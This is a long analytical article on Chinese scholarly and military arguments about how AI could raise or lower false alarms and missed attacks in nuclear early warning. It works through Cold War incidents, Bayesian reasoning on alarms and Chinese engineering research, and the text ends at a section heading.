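# Chinese expert arguments on false alarms, spoofing and shortened decision time in AI-assisted nuclear warning

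## How nuclear warning works and who in China writes about AI in it

Nuclear warning means detecting a possible missile attack, judging whether it is real and reporting that judgement to leaders. It is part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which comprises the people, sensors, networks and procedures through which a state warns and orders its nuclear forces. Since at least 2018, Chinese scholars have written about how artificial intelligence might affect this work. Some fear that it will produce more false warnings, make officers defer to machines, give an enemy new ways to deceive the system and leave leaders less time to think. Others expect it to filter out false warnings and give leaders more time. Occasionally the same author holds both views.

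The American warning system is a useful example of how the parts fit together, because it is the best documented and Chinese authors often write with it in mind.

### From a launch to an order

Harvey (2024), in *U.S. Nuclear Command and Control for the 21st Century*, lists four functions of the American system: detecting and characterising an attack, convening the president and senior advisers, sending an authenticated order to the forces, and keeping control of surviving forces. Warning is the first function, and it provides the information that the president and advisers need when they confer.

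Nuclear warning begins with infrared satellites, which can detect the hot plume from a ballistic missile's engines during the few minutes they burn after launch. The United States uses the Space-Based Infrared System, a set of satellites in geosynchronous and highly elliptical orbits that it plans to replace. The satellites detect that something hot is rising, and roughly where. After the engines shut down and the bright plume disappears, large ground radars detect the object when it climbs above their horizon and measure its path. Computers use that path to calculate where and when it will come down.

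According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment system collates data from space and ground sensors, including sensors that detect nuclear explosions, to assess whether North America or US assets or allies are under attack. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) write in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* that software compares the incoming data with preset thresholds, such as a strong heat signature or a ballistic trajectory, and automatically raises an alert when the data exceed them. The alert goes over secure channels to command centres such as the National Military Command Center, where senior officers check it against other sources before deciding what to do.

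If the alert stands, the president joins an emergency conference with the defense secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other military advisers. They present the assessment, and the head of Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, explains the options for retaliation. The president can choose from plans prepared in advance or, if there is time, ask for a new one. Any launch order goes out with codes that prove the president's identity. According to the late Bruce Blair, an authority on nuclear command cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), land-based missiles fire about two minutes after an order for immediate launch, submarines fire in about fifteen, and nobody can take the order back.

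All of this has to happen while the missile is in flight if the president wants to fire before the attack lands. A missile from Russian territory would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast perhaps half that. Analysts quoted by the Congressional Research Service estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to decide, after allowing for the mechanical steps. The president can also wait, since submarines at sea and bombers already in the air may survive the first strike.

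### Two errors and one safeguard

A warning system can fail in two ways. A false alarm, or false positive, is a warning of attack when there is none. A missed attack, or false negative, is a real attack that the system fails to report. Kania (2019), in *Emerging Technologies, Emerging Challenges*, defines the two errors by their outcomes, as a mistaken launch and a failure to launch. It helps to distinguish the warning from the launch, because several people have a chance to stop an alarm from leading to war. Much of the argument about AI concerns whether those people would still stop it.

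The main American safeguard against false alarms is called dual phenomenology, and it requires two physically different kinds of sensor to each confirm an attack. The Congressional Research Service gives radar and infrared satellites as the example. A single cause seldom produces a false reading in both. Sunlight glinting off high cloud may resemble a rocket plume to an infrared sensor, but it produces no radar track of a warhead. Two infrared satellites could both make the same mistake. The rule delays confirmation, because the radar cannot detect a missile until it has risen into view.

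Accounts differ slightly on how strict the rule is. Saltini and colleagues write that the American system triggers an alert only when at least two independent sensor systems have detected a threat. The Nautilus Institute's *USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534 16 Missile EW and NC3*, a commentary on Strategic Command's instruction, describes dual phenomenology as a way to set the threat level of a possible missile event that satellites have already detected. On that description, a single detection enters the reporting chain, and the second sensor determines how seriously officers take it. The difference matters for AI because a model could change a warning's threat level while the rule remained in place.

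### Where AI could enter

Nuclear warning and command systems already use automation. Saltini and colleagues list software that assesses threats from raw sensor data, tracks the readiness of forces, sets out options for commanders and composes launch messages once a person has decided. In conventional software, an engineer sets the threshold and can say what it is. A machine-learning model derives its dividing line from examples, so its judgement depends on what those examples contained, and nobody may be able to state the line in words.

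Such models have four obvious uses. They could sort sensor data, using pattern recognition to separate ordinary activity from a possible launch faster than existing methods do. They could also classify objects, for instance by telling a warhead from the decoys that fly with it. Later in the process, they might estimate an adversary's intent from changes in its behaviour across satellite images, intercepted signals and intelligence reports. In the conference itself, they could draft and rank possible responses within moments. Sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors into one judgement, applies to the first two uses.

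Saltini and colleagues acknowledge that they infer much of this. Because large parts of the American system are secret, they rely on public statements, such as the 2025 testimony in which General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, described AI as central to modernising NC3. Their list is a good guide to where AI could be used, but weaker evidence that it is already used there.

Chinese writers divide the uses of AI in a similar way. In *Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control*, an annotated survey of the Chinese literature, Su and Yuan (2023) quote analysts who see three ways to combine AI with nuclear weapons: better intelligence analysis and decision support, including faster and more accurate identification of a nuclear attack; better command and control systems; and launchers with more autonomy. Only the third gives machines more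 control over the weapons themselves, while the first two leave the launch order with people and change what those people know when they give it.

Official promises mostly concern the order to use nuclear weapons. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review committed the country to keeping a "human in the loop", meaning that a person must approve the decision before the system acts. This commitment covers all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions, which includes warning. But it doesn't specify what the person must check or with what evidence, so an officer who approves a conclusion on a screen without seeing the readings behind it is still in the loop. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Jamestown Foundation observed in a June 2025 article on Chinese views that a state can honour such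 a commitment and still use AI in most of the earlier steps.

Two Chinese scholars make the same point in *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* ("AI development, applications and governance in China and the United States"), a June 2026 collection from Tsinghua University (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Sun Chenghao considers a complete ban on AI in NC3 unrealistic and wants the two governments to look for further red lines that both could accept. Qi Haotian argues that AI enters at many points in a large system of people and machines, and that the hard problem for governments is managing that whole system rather than preventing a machine from launching weapons itself.

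### Why early warning matters more to China than it used to

China adopted a policy of no first use after its first nuclear test in 1964 and built its nuclear force to suit that policy. Cunningham (2019), in *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Systems of the People's Republic of China*, describes a land-based missile force meant to absorb a nuclear attack and then retaliate. The Central Military Commission, the country's top military body, commanded the missile units directly. In peacetime, the force stored warheads apart from missiles, in a depot tunnelled into a mountain in Shaanxi province, and released them only when the leadership raised the alert level. Leaders chose strict control over making the force more likely to survive.

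A force like that can function with poor early warning. Its leaders mainly need to know whether nuclear weapons have exploded on Chinese territory, and in 1974 the military began building a system to detect such explosions. Its official glossary lists seismic waves, radiation and electromagnetic pulse among the signs to look for. A nuclear explosion is hard to mistake for anything else, while a hot spot in an infrared image is much easier to misread. A state that waits for an explosion before firing therefore has far less to fear from false alarms than one that plans to fire earlier.

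China appears to be moving from the first position toward the second. In 2019 Cunningham counted three large phased-array radars, in Heilongjiang, Fujian and Xinjiang, and no warning satellites. Cunningham thought an operational space-based system was probably about a decade away, but it seems to have arrived sooner. The US Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China*, published in December 2025, says China "probably made progress" during 2024 toward an early warning counterstrike capability. An early warning counterstrike is a retaliatory strike launched after an attack is detected but before the first warhead explodes, and is the Chinese counterpart of the American launch on warning.

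The department's evidence has several parts:

- **Satellites.** China launched two more Huoyan-1 satellites, probably with infrared sensors, into geosynchronous orbit in 2024 and early 2025. Its warning satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch, and an alert reaches a command centre within three to four minutes.
- **Radars.** Large phased-array radars can detect incoming missiles thousands of kilometres away and can probably corroborate the satellites' alerts.
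- **Missiles.** The military has probably loaded more than 100 silos, spread over three fields, with solid-fuel missiles of the DF-31 class. In December 2024 it launched several intercontinental missiles in quick succession from a training centre, as a counterstrike of this kind would require.

The department qualifies the warning times with "reportedly" and gives no source for them. They also cover only the period from launch to the arrival of an alert. No outsider has established how long Chinese officers would take to assess that alert or how the leadership would confer. Kania thought it likely that only Xi Jinping, as chairman of the Central Military Commission, could authorise a nuclear attack.

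The old storage practice is also hard to reconcile with the new aim. A launch within minutes leaves no time to bring warheads out of a mountain in Shaanxi, so an early warning counterstrike can work only if at least some missiles already carry their warheads. The missiles loaded in silos could be carrying them, but the loading alone does not prove that they are.

China maintains its pledge of no first use. Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, notes that the November 2025 white paper on arms control repeats the pledge and also lists strategic early warning and rapid response among the capabilities that China's nuclear force should have. Some Chinese military writing treats these capabilities as compatible with the pledge. Kania cites the 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, a text from the Chinese military's academy, for the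 view that a faster counterattack can still count as a second strike. That reasoning holds only if the warning is correct, because a nuclear launch on a false alarm would be first use, whatever China's leaders believed at the time.

It is unclear whether China has a rule like dual phenomenology. Richter and Tom (2026) point out in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* that China now has the hardware for one, with both satellites and radars in place. They suspect the safeguard itself is missing, but concede that the secrecy around the system rules out a confident judgement.

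### The authors and where they work

The Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), a think tank at Tsinghua University in Beijing, says it was founded in November 2018. It has held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI and international security with the Brookings Institution in Washington since October 2019, and several ministries, including the foreign ministry, commission research from it. Xiao Qian is its deputy director, Sun Chenghao is an associate research fellow, and Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), is a senior fellow. Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng wrote a report on AI and international security in the centre's series. Saalman dates the report to August 2018, three months before the founding date CISS gives, so either one date is wrong or CISS added an older paper to the series.

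These authors address nuclear risk indirectly. Chen and Zhu argue that better reconnaissance could give distrustful governments more credible information about one another, but worry that it could also expose mobile missiles and weaken confidence in retaliation. Richter and Tom describe a 2024 piece in which Zhou warned that higher nuclear readiness among all the major powers would make false alarms more likely, which they read as an indirect criticism of China's own posture. Xiao's essay in the 2026 collection concerns AI accidents in general, which governments may struggle to tell from deliberate attacks. Even in that CISS volume, the fullest treatment of AI in strategic decisions comes from a guest, Qi Haotian, who teaches at Peking University.

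The more detailed arguments about how warning systems work often come from outside CISS. In an April 2025 article for the news site *The Paper*, Zhang Gaosheng, a researcher at the China Institute of International Studies in Beijing, described several ways AI in NC3 could raise the risk of escalation. The most important authors on this subject in Shanghai are Cai Cuihong and Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University, along with Ding Yi. Lu Chuanying, a professor at Tongji University, also in Shanghai, has argued that opaque AI in nuclear control systems would make people doubt the systems' decisions in an emergency. The optimists are also spread across different institutions. Saalman cites an academic at Dalian Maritime University who argued in 2022 that AI could make early warning more reliable and so reduce misjudgement.

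Military authors work in different fields. Analysts at the National University of Defense Technology write about strategy, and the Jamestown Foundation credits them with arguing that cyberattacks could paralyse nuclear systems and add to the pressure to use the weapons. At the Air Force Early Warning Academy, engineers such as Li Wenjie study what causes false alarms in infrared satellites and how to suppress them. Researchers linked to the Korla missile test complex in Xinjiang work on recognising ballistic missiles using several sensors at once. In 2021, a writer in *PLA Daily*, the military's official newspaper, used two Cold War false alarms to argue against automated retaliation.

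### What such writing can show

None of these texts shows how a Chinese command centre works. Saalman describes official Chinese documents on nuclear forces as having offered guiding principles more than operational specifics, and most of what outsiders know comes from secondary sources. Scholarly essays cannot supply the missing specifics, but they do show which dangers Chinese specialists take seriously and what they are willing to say in public. The engineering papers also show which problems military institutes spend their time on, though a published method for suppressing false alarms does not prove that the method is used on a satellite.

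Some Chinese sources carry more weight than others. Cunningham based her account of the command system on textbooks for PLA officers, histories by officers and decision-makers, and military newspapers, with selected secondary works. By that standard, an edition of *The Science of Military Strategy* is better evidence of doctrine than an op-ed in *PLA Daily*, which is better evidence than a professor's article on a news site. The CISS authors have a route to officials through their centre's ministry commissions, but that does not make their essays policy. The Jamestown Foundation article, which surveys such writing, acknowledges that analysis of this kind has limited predictive power.

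Many Chinese authors describe the US system rather than China's, and many work from Western texts. For example, Su and Yuan quote two PLA analysts whose discussion of AI in the nuclear field follows a 2019 article by James Johnson in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*. When a Chinese article and a Western one name the same danger, the Western one may be the source, so their agreement adds little evidence for that danger.

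The American evidence is also limited, because outsiders cannot check the intelligence behind the Pentagon's judgements about Chinese satellites and silos, and those judgements come from a government that plans against the force it is describing. War on the Rocks noted that many data points in the 2025 edition of the Pentagon's report stop in late 2024 or early 2025, so much of the public picture of China's warning system is close to two years old.

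## Why AI could raise or lower the number of false alarms

Chinese authors who fear that AI will make false alarms worse see different dangers, mostly without saying that they differ. Some expect AI to raise false alarms more often, while others worry that nobody will be able to stop one.

### Why some Chinese authors expect more

Chen Xi, Ge Tengfei and Song Daoqing worry mainly about stopping false alarms. In a 2021 article in the *Journal of Intelligence*, which Su and Yuan quote in translation, they observe that many countries have already automated parts of nuclear warning, command and missile targeting. They argue that "intelligent" warning makes a false alarm hard to interrupt, and that this greatly increases the risk of false alarms and misjudgements. Their reason supports only part of that conclusion, because officers' inability to interrupt false alarms means more will reach the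 leadership, not that the system will raise more.

Interrupting would be hard partly because, according to another passage that Su and Yuan quote, an intelligent system's warnings are often difficult to verify in the real world. Their footnote is ambiguous about the source, but the page number fits the article by Chen, Ge and Song. An officer who doubts a warning needs something to check it against, and while a missile is in flight there may be little except the data the model has already used.

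Wu Xiaolong, Shi Shaozhu and Xia Liangbin argue in the *Aerodynamic Missile Journal* (2020) that nuclear security depends on reliability and trust, and that AI behaves in ways its users can neither predict nor explain. They expect this to make accidents and errors more likely. A May 2020 commentary in PLA Daily uses the same Chinese phrase about accidents and errors, so the two texts may share a source and should probably not count as independent support.

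The newspaper adds that when several sides deploy AI on one battlefield, the systems interfere with one another and each becomes more fragile. It predicts that the major powers will take the risk anyway, because none of them dares to fall behind. These claims concern war in general, but they would apply to nuclear warning if, for example, a model had to interpret the behaviour of an adversary's partly automated forces, which might act in ways that no human commander had before.

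Xu Jing, Wu Hao and Tang Chuan (2021), also quoted by Su and Yuan, doubt that AI can distinguish a threat from a system fault as accurately as a person can. This claim is narrower and easier to test. They are discussing military AI broadly, including weapons that must tell soldiers from civilians, but mistaking a fault for a threat caused one of the American false alarms described below.

The fear that machines could miscalculate or that AI could cause accidents extends beyond Chinese experts. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) lists both among the dangers that a growing number of studies discuss.

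Zhou Bo warns that higher readiness would bring more false alarms. His warning would apply even without AI, because forces at high readiness move more missiles and hold more exercises, which gives the other side's sensors more to misread. These forces can also fire sooner, which makes a false alarm more dangerous.

### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, data from a simulated attack got into live missile-warning computers. Screens showed a large Soviet missile attack at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado, at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. Fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president. Officers contacted the satellite and radar stations, which had detected nothing, and the alert ended after about six minutes.

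The false alarm on 3 June 1980 came from a hardware failure. NORAD's computers constantly sent test messages to the other command posts in the format of an attack report, with a zero where the number of missiles would go. A faulty chip worth 46 cents began replacing zeros with twos. Screens at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles coming from submarines, then many more, and bomber crews started their engines. But the numbers kept changing and differed between command posts, and the sensors again detected no missiles. Officers called off the alert within minutes. The same thing happened three days later, while engineers were still looking for the fault.

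In the Soviet case, the error began with the sensor. On 26 September 1983, less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, a satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had a few minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. Messmer (2025) recounts in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* that Petrov thought the United States was unlikely to attack with only five missiles, and knew that the system was new and relatively untested. He did not report an attack. The system had mistaken sunlight passing through clouds for missiles. Petrov later received an official reprimand for not following protocol.

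According to Richter and Tom, the *PLA Daily* writer who argued against automated retaliation in 2021 used the 1980 and 1983 incidents as examples. They support that argument well because in both cases the machine was wrong and people held back. They are weaker evidence about AI in warning, since neither system used machine learning and a different officer might have done worse than Petrov did in 1983. CNAS's *The critical human element in the machine age of warfare* (2017) suggests that if Petrov had simply trusted the system, he could have set off a worldwide nuclear war. However, his superiors would still have had to believe the report and then decide to fire.

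A China-US Focus article on nuclear safeguards uses a 1995 case from Russia as its example of how a state might use nuclear weapons by mistake. Russian radar picked up a scientific rocket launched from Norway. The radar was working, but for several minutes the Russians could not be sure that the rocket was harmless.

### The chance that an alarm is real

Petrov judged the alarm partly by how plausible an attack was, quite apart from what the satellites reported. Bayes' rule is the formula for combining the two. It gives the probability that an attack is under way once the alarm has sounded:

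$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{d\,p}{d\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

Here $p$ is the chance of an attack on a given day before anyone looks at the sensors, $d$ is the share of attacks the system detects, and $f$ is the chance that it raises a false alarm on a day without an attack.

The following figures are illustrative, since no government publishes real ones. Suppose the chance of an attack is one in a million per day, and a warning system detects 99% of attacks and raises one false alarm per 10,000 days. Over a million days there would be about one real attack and 100 false alarms, so an alarm would have about a 1% chance of being real. If a crisis raised the chance of an attack to one in a thousand per day, an alarm from the same system would have about a 91% chance of being real.

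| False-alarm rate | Chance that an alarm is real in calm times (one attack per million days) | Chance that an alarm is real in a crisis (one attack per thousand days) |
|---|---|---|
| One per 1,000 days | 0.1% | 50% |
| One per 10,000 days | 1% | 91% |
| One per 100,000 days | 9% | 99% |

One false alarm per 10,000 days is one every 27 years. NORAD had three serious false alarms in seven months, counting the repeat in June 1980, so the rate in the middle row is much lower than NORAD's in that period.

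The 91% also depends on the false-alarm rate staying the same when the crisis begins, which Zhou's argument gives reason to doubt. If greater activity on both sides made false alarms ten times as frequent, an alarm during the crisis would be 50% likely to be real. Leaders who had learned the system's error rate in peacetime would trust its alarms too much when an alarm was most likely to lead to a launch.

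Petrov's reasoning also fits the formula. He could see that five missiles were an odd way to start a nuclear war without knowing how often the satellites made mistakes. Suppose that only one real attack in a hundred would begin with five missiles, and that the satellites' false alarms always showed five. The 91% would then fall to about 9%. A model could make the same inference, but only if its designers had given it assumptions about what a real attack would look like. Those assumptions would come from doctrine and guesswork, because there is no record of nuclear missile attacks to learn from.

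### Political tension as an input

Some Chinese authors want AI to use much more than sensor data. In a 2022 article that Su and Yuan quote, Han Hongtao suggests that AI could help a military predict how an opponent will deploy and use its nuclear weapons. Han writes that AI might also identify attacks that are or may be under way more quickly and reliably by using machine learning to cross-check intelligence. Such a model would probably treat signs of political tension, such as troop movements, intercepted messages or the tone of official statements, as evidence of an attack.

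For example, the model might alert officers whenever it puts the chance of an attack above 50%. In calm times it would give a patch of sunlit cloud a score of 1% and send no alert, but in a crisis it would give the same patch 91% and send one. Its false alarms would therefore cluster in crises. Its overall record could still look excellent, because calm days greatly outnumber tense ones.

This reasoning would be correct if the assumptions were right. An alarm is more likely to be genuine during a crisis. But nobody has measured the chance of an attack on a given day of a crisis. If it were one in 100,000 instead of one in a thousand, the alarm would have only a 9% chance of being real, but the model would output 91% because the assumed chance of an attack was too high.

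Officers might also count the crisis twice. Someone who sees "91%" on a screen may think it reflects only the sensor data and then revise it upward because relations are bad. In the example, adjusting for the crisis a second time raises the estimate to about 99.99%, although the sensors have provided no new information. This mistake would be much harder to make if the screen showed the sensor evidence and the political assumption separately instead of as a single combined score.

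A feedback loop could also develop. If one state raised its readiness because of a false alarm, the other state's model might increase its estimate of the likelihood of an attack. The second state's response would then appear to confirm the original alarm.

### Why the error rate is hard to know

Several Chinese authors argue that there is too little data to train military AI models properly. Cai Cuihong and Dai Liting (2022) cite limited early-warning data as one reason to expect AI to have little effect on nuclear deterrence in the short term. Writing the same year about military command in general, Zhao Wei, Ye Jun and Wang Bin complain that datasets are small and lack labels showing which judgements were correct. They add that nobody has yet tested threat-assessment algorithms on data from actual combat. The Jamestown Foundation cites a Chinese observer who thinks scarce data would make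 AI unreliable, especially in nuclear systems. Messmer agrees that little data from nuclear crises exists and adds that peacetime data differs from crisis data, so a model that works well in peacetime may misinterpret data during a crisis.

Hundreds of rockets go into space or on test flights every year, and infrared satellites can record their plumes, so a model has plenty of examples to learn what a launch looks like. But it lacks examples of a nuclear attack, so a model that recognises launches very well may still be poor at deciding whether several launches at once are an attack, an exercise or a fault.

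More training data would not solve the separate problem of measuring the error rate. Statisticians use a rule of thumb that after $n$ days without a false alarm, one can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3 in $n$. Showing that a system raises fewer than one false alarm per 10,000 days would therefore take about 30,000 days, or 82 years, without a single one. The detection rate is easier to test. About 300 launches without a miss would support a claim of 99% detection, but these would be peacetime launches, most of them announced in advance.

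Engineers can test a new model on years of quiet days in a short time by running it on old recordings. But Cunningham found no Chinese warning satellites in 2019, so any archive from an operational Chinese system can cover only about seven years. If a model raised no false alarms over that period, this would show only that its rate was below about one per 850 days. At that rate, an alarm in the illustrative crisis would be slightly more likely to be false than real. A retrained model may also make different mistakes, so its predecessor's record no longer fully applies.

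The usual answer to scarce data is simulation. Zhao, Ye and Wang propose using online war games to produce large training datasets. Games can provide many examples of people making decisions under pressure, but the players know that nobody will die. Simulated sensor data, meanwhile, includes only the causes of false alarms that its designers thought of. A model that Soviet engineers trained on simulated data in 1982 would have learned to ignore sunlight on clouds only if the engineers had already recognised the problem.

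The 1979 incident is an especially hard case for training models on simulated attacks. The false data came from a simulated attack and presumably resembled what American officers expected from a Soviet one. A model trained this way might have rated an attack as more likely that day than on any other.

### Whether AI can tell real warnings from false ones

Wu, Shi and Xia warn of unpredictable errors in their 2020 article, but they also say that AI could identify nuclear attacks faster and more accurately. Both claims can be true, since a system can be more accurate on average and still fail in ways that nobody expects. They do not say which effect they think is larger. Richter and Tom report that several Chinese analysts believe AI could distinguish real alarms from false ones, and cite a 2022 article by Zhang Huang and Du Yanyun.

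American writers make similar claims, usually with conditions. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024) argues that AI could reduce nuclear risk by improving early warning, if militaries implement it properly and do not let it replace human judgement. NTI (2021) concludes that the effects of AI in nuclear-weapon systems can be good or bad, depending on the application.

The Chinese strategists say AI can reduce false alarms but don't describe a test of this claim. Engineers give more detail about how false alarms could be reduced. In 2021, Liu Hongliang, Chen Chao and Yue Kai published a method that does this by combining several scans. After a possible detection, the software predicts where a real target would appear next and searches that area, called a gate. Random noise seldom appears in the gate several times in a row. If it appeared there in one scan out of a hundred,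 for example, three in a row would happen by chance only once in a million.

That calculation assumes that the noise in each scan is independent of the noise in the last. Sunlight on a cloud may persist from one scan to the next, so this method might not have prevented the Soviet false alarm. Li Wenjie and colleagues took a more suitable approach in 2019 by studying the radiation from the objects behind such false alarms, so that later systems could learn to recognise them. AI is best suited to filtering out false alarms of this kind, because their causes are physical and recur, and engineers can collect examples of them.

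An AI filter on the satellite data would not have helped much with the American incidents. In 1980 the sensors were working properly and the fault was in the equipment that passed messages between command posts, so the filter would not have detected it. Software that compared the outgoing messages with the sensor readings would have caught the fault immediately, without AI. The same comparison would have exposed the simulated attack in 1979, as it did when officers made it by telephone. In the Norwegian case, a model might have recognised the rocket as harmless from its path, but an advance notice that reached the radar crew would have been more reliable. Norway had sent one, but the Russian authorities failed to pass it on.

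A filter could still be worth having. If it removed nine out of ten false alarms in the illustrative example without missing any more attacks, the system would raise a false alarm about once every 270 years instead of once every 27, giving officers far fewer chances to make a fatal mistake. But an alarm in calm times would still be false about nine times out of ten, and the officers on duty might never have seen an alarm before and would know that the system was almost never wrong.

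## Combining sensors, and the fear of missing a real attack

Requiring stronger evidence before a warning system raises an alarm reduces false alarms but increases the chance of missing a real attack. Strategists can discuss one error without the other, but engineers have to consider both because someone must choose a numerical threshold that sets the balance between them.

### The alarm threshold

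Sunlit cloud, fires and electrical noise sometimes exceed an infrared system's alarm threshold, and a faint launch sometimes falls below it. Raising the threshold therefore reduces false alarms but makes the system miss more launches.

Reducing missed attacks means accepting more false alarms, and how many more depends on how different launches look from everything else. Suppose the software scores each reading. Ordinary background averages 0 and real launches average 6, and both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

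| Alarm threshold | Chance that a background reading raises a false alarm | Share of real launches missed |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.2% |
| 3.7 | 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| 4.3 | 1 in 100,000 | 4% |

Engineers have to separate launches from the background more clearly to reduce both errors at once, with a better sensor or a better model. If launches averaged 7 instead of 6, the strictest threshold in the table would miss 0.3% of them instead of 4%. AI would have to bring this kind of improvement to justify the optimists' hopes. A claim that a model has halved false alarms means little unless we also know what share of real launches it missed. *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), raises the possibility that greater reliance on AI could also make both errors worse.

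The best place for the threshold depends on how bad each error would be. Let $C_F$ be the harm from acting on a false alarm and $C_M$ the harm from ignoring a real attack. Leaders keep the expected harm as low as possible if they act on a warning only when the probability of an attack exceeds

$$q^* = \frac{C_F}{C_F + C_M}$$

If acting on a false alarm would be 99 times as bad as ignoring a real attack, leaders should wait until they are 99% sure the attack is real. If the two would be equally bad, 50% is enough. A country loses little by waiting if most of its missiles would survive a first strike, but it has much more to fear from a missed warning if it expects to lose most of them on the ground.

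Many Chinese military researchers worry about that kind of loss. *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a New York Times review of more than 100 recent Chinese studies in which researchers warn that AI could help American forces detect, track and strike China's missiles faster. China has about 620 warheads, and its strategy depends on enough of them surviving to hit back.

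### Saalman's study of 904 texts

Lora Saalman's "Fear of false negatives", published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in April 2018, discusses AI and China's nuclear posture. Saalman analysed 904 Chinese-language technical writings on AI. According to Richter and Tom, the writers were mainly concerned with finding solutions for false negatives, unlike American military analysts. Messmer describes the more familiar Western worry about false positives, which preoccupy nuclear analysts because of incidents like the 1983 Soviet false alarm.

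The contrast may partly reflect the writers' professions. Engineers of any nationality who write about detection usually start with targets that existing methods miss, while military analysts are more likely to start with a crisis that goes wrong. Comparing Chinese engineers with American engineers would be a fairer test of national differences in thinking.

The figure of 904 is also weaker evidence than it seems. It counts technical writings on AI, and Richter and Tom do not report how many dealt with nuclear warning or how Saalman identified each author's main concern. A paper on finding small ships in satellite images could count as concern about false negatives even if its author had never thought about nuclear war. The date also matters, because China's satellite warning barely existed in 2018, and a country that can hardly detect a launch from space will naturally worry first about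 missing one.

Later evidence partly supports the finding. According to Richter and Tom, the 2020 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy* treats rapid response and land-based missiles on high alert as prerequisites for developing the nuclear force, and hardly mentions false alarms. The studies in the New York Times review show why a missed attack would frighten Chinese planners, although they are about American forces finding Chinese missiles rather than Chinese sensors failing to detect American missiles.

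Other evidence points the opposite way, toward concern about false alarms. *Launch on warning* (Gorgoń, 2026) cites the 2013 edition of the same military text, which allows a counterstrike before enemy warheads land only once it is certain that the enemy has launched nuclear missiles. It also reports that Chinese analysts want more sensors to confirm incoming missiles with confidence, which is a concern about false alarms, or at least about both false alarms and missed attacks. One of the military's academies has also published a review of how to suppress false alarms.

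### What the engineers propose

In *A Review of False Alarm Suppression Technology*, from the Air Force Early Warning Academy in Wuhan, Li, Yan and colleagues (2020) warn that false alarms waste military resources, make duty officers less vigilant and distort leaders' judgement. They add that a false alarm could even lead to a mistaken counterattack. Lower vigilance also makes missed attacks more likely, since an officer who has seen many false alarms is more likely to dismiss a real warning.

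They divide the causes of false alarms into the environment and the system itself. Ice crystals in high cirrus clouds can reflect sunlight straight at the satellite, as can snow, desert or a calm sea. Forest fires, factories and aircraft give off their own heat. In December 1990, an American satellite system warned of a missile that turned out to be a B-52 bomber in flight. Within the system, the causes are hardware or software faults and electronic noise, which engineers can filter but never eliminate.

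Li and colleagues also report that in 2014 the American Space-Based Infrared System recorded more than 8,000 infrared events, of which only 403 were missiles. They present this alongside famous false alarms, which is a little misleading, because an infrared event is not yet a warning of attack. Later stages of the system apparently discard about 95% of what the sensors detect.

The review covers five groups of remedies. Two clean up the image, one by reducing the detector's noise and the other by subtracting the background. A third monitors the equipment for faults, increasingly with AI that learns from past failures. The last two determine what counts as a target, and they most directly affect the trade-off between false alarms and missed attacks.

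Tracking algorithms use several consecutive images. The simpler approach applies a threshold to each image and then checks whether the remaining points move like a missile. The alternative follows every candidate through several images before applying the threshold, so evidence of a faint target can accumulate. Li and colleagues write that this second approach raises fewer false alarms and detects more targets under the same conditions. However, it needs so much processing and storage that it can hardly run in real time.

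A strict version of the multi-scan method that Liu, Chen and Yue proposed in 2021 would also lose real targets along with the noise. If a satellite detects a faint missile in 95% of scans, it will detect it in all three scans only 86% of the time. Designers can compensate by lowering the threshold for each scan or by accepting two detections out of three.

The last remedy in the review uses machine learning directly. Li and colleagues propose building a library of false-alarm causes from records of hot spots on the ground, surface reflectivity, weather and satellite orbits. A classifier trained on the library would examine each target that passes the alarm threshold. If it recognised a known cause, it would prompt the operator, who would make the judgement. Because it examines only those targets, the classifier cannot detect a launch that the sensor missed. It could also cause a new miss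 if it labelled a real missile as sunlight and the operator accepted the label.

An earlier paper from the academy, *Radiation characteristics analysis of space false alarm sources* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2019), would supply material for such a library. The 2020 review gives the Moon and sunlit spacecraft as examples of such space sources, and explains that they can resemble missiles because they move similarly relative to the satellite. Sunlit cloud, which caused the Soviet alarm, is a separate problem.

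Researchers at the academy have also worked on combining sensors. In *Temporal-Spatial Sequential Fusion Recognition Method of Ballistic Missile Target*, Li Changxi, Zhou and colleagues (2017) use a fuzzy neural network, which works with degrees of membership, so an object can be partly missile-like instead of simply a missile or not. The network combines several features from several sensors, then merges the result with the next moment's. It repeats this until the total passes a recognition threshold, when it makes a decision. The researchers report that the method worked in experiments and coped well with noise. Lin Han, Li Changxi and Chen Lijuan published another paper on the same type of network in 2018.

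A method like this reduces errors but takes more time. If each round of data multiplied the odds of a missile by ten, a network starting from even odds would need four rounds to reach 10,000 to 1 and six to reach a million to 1. As with the multi-scan method, sunlight that stayed on a cloud could cause a false alarm, because the network would treat each look as independent evidence.

All of these are research proposals rather than accounts of deployed systems.

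### Two confirmations or one combined verdict

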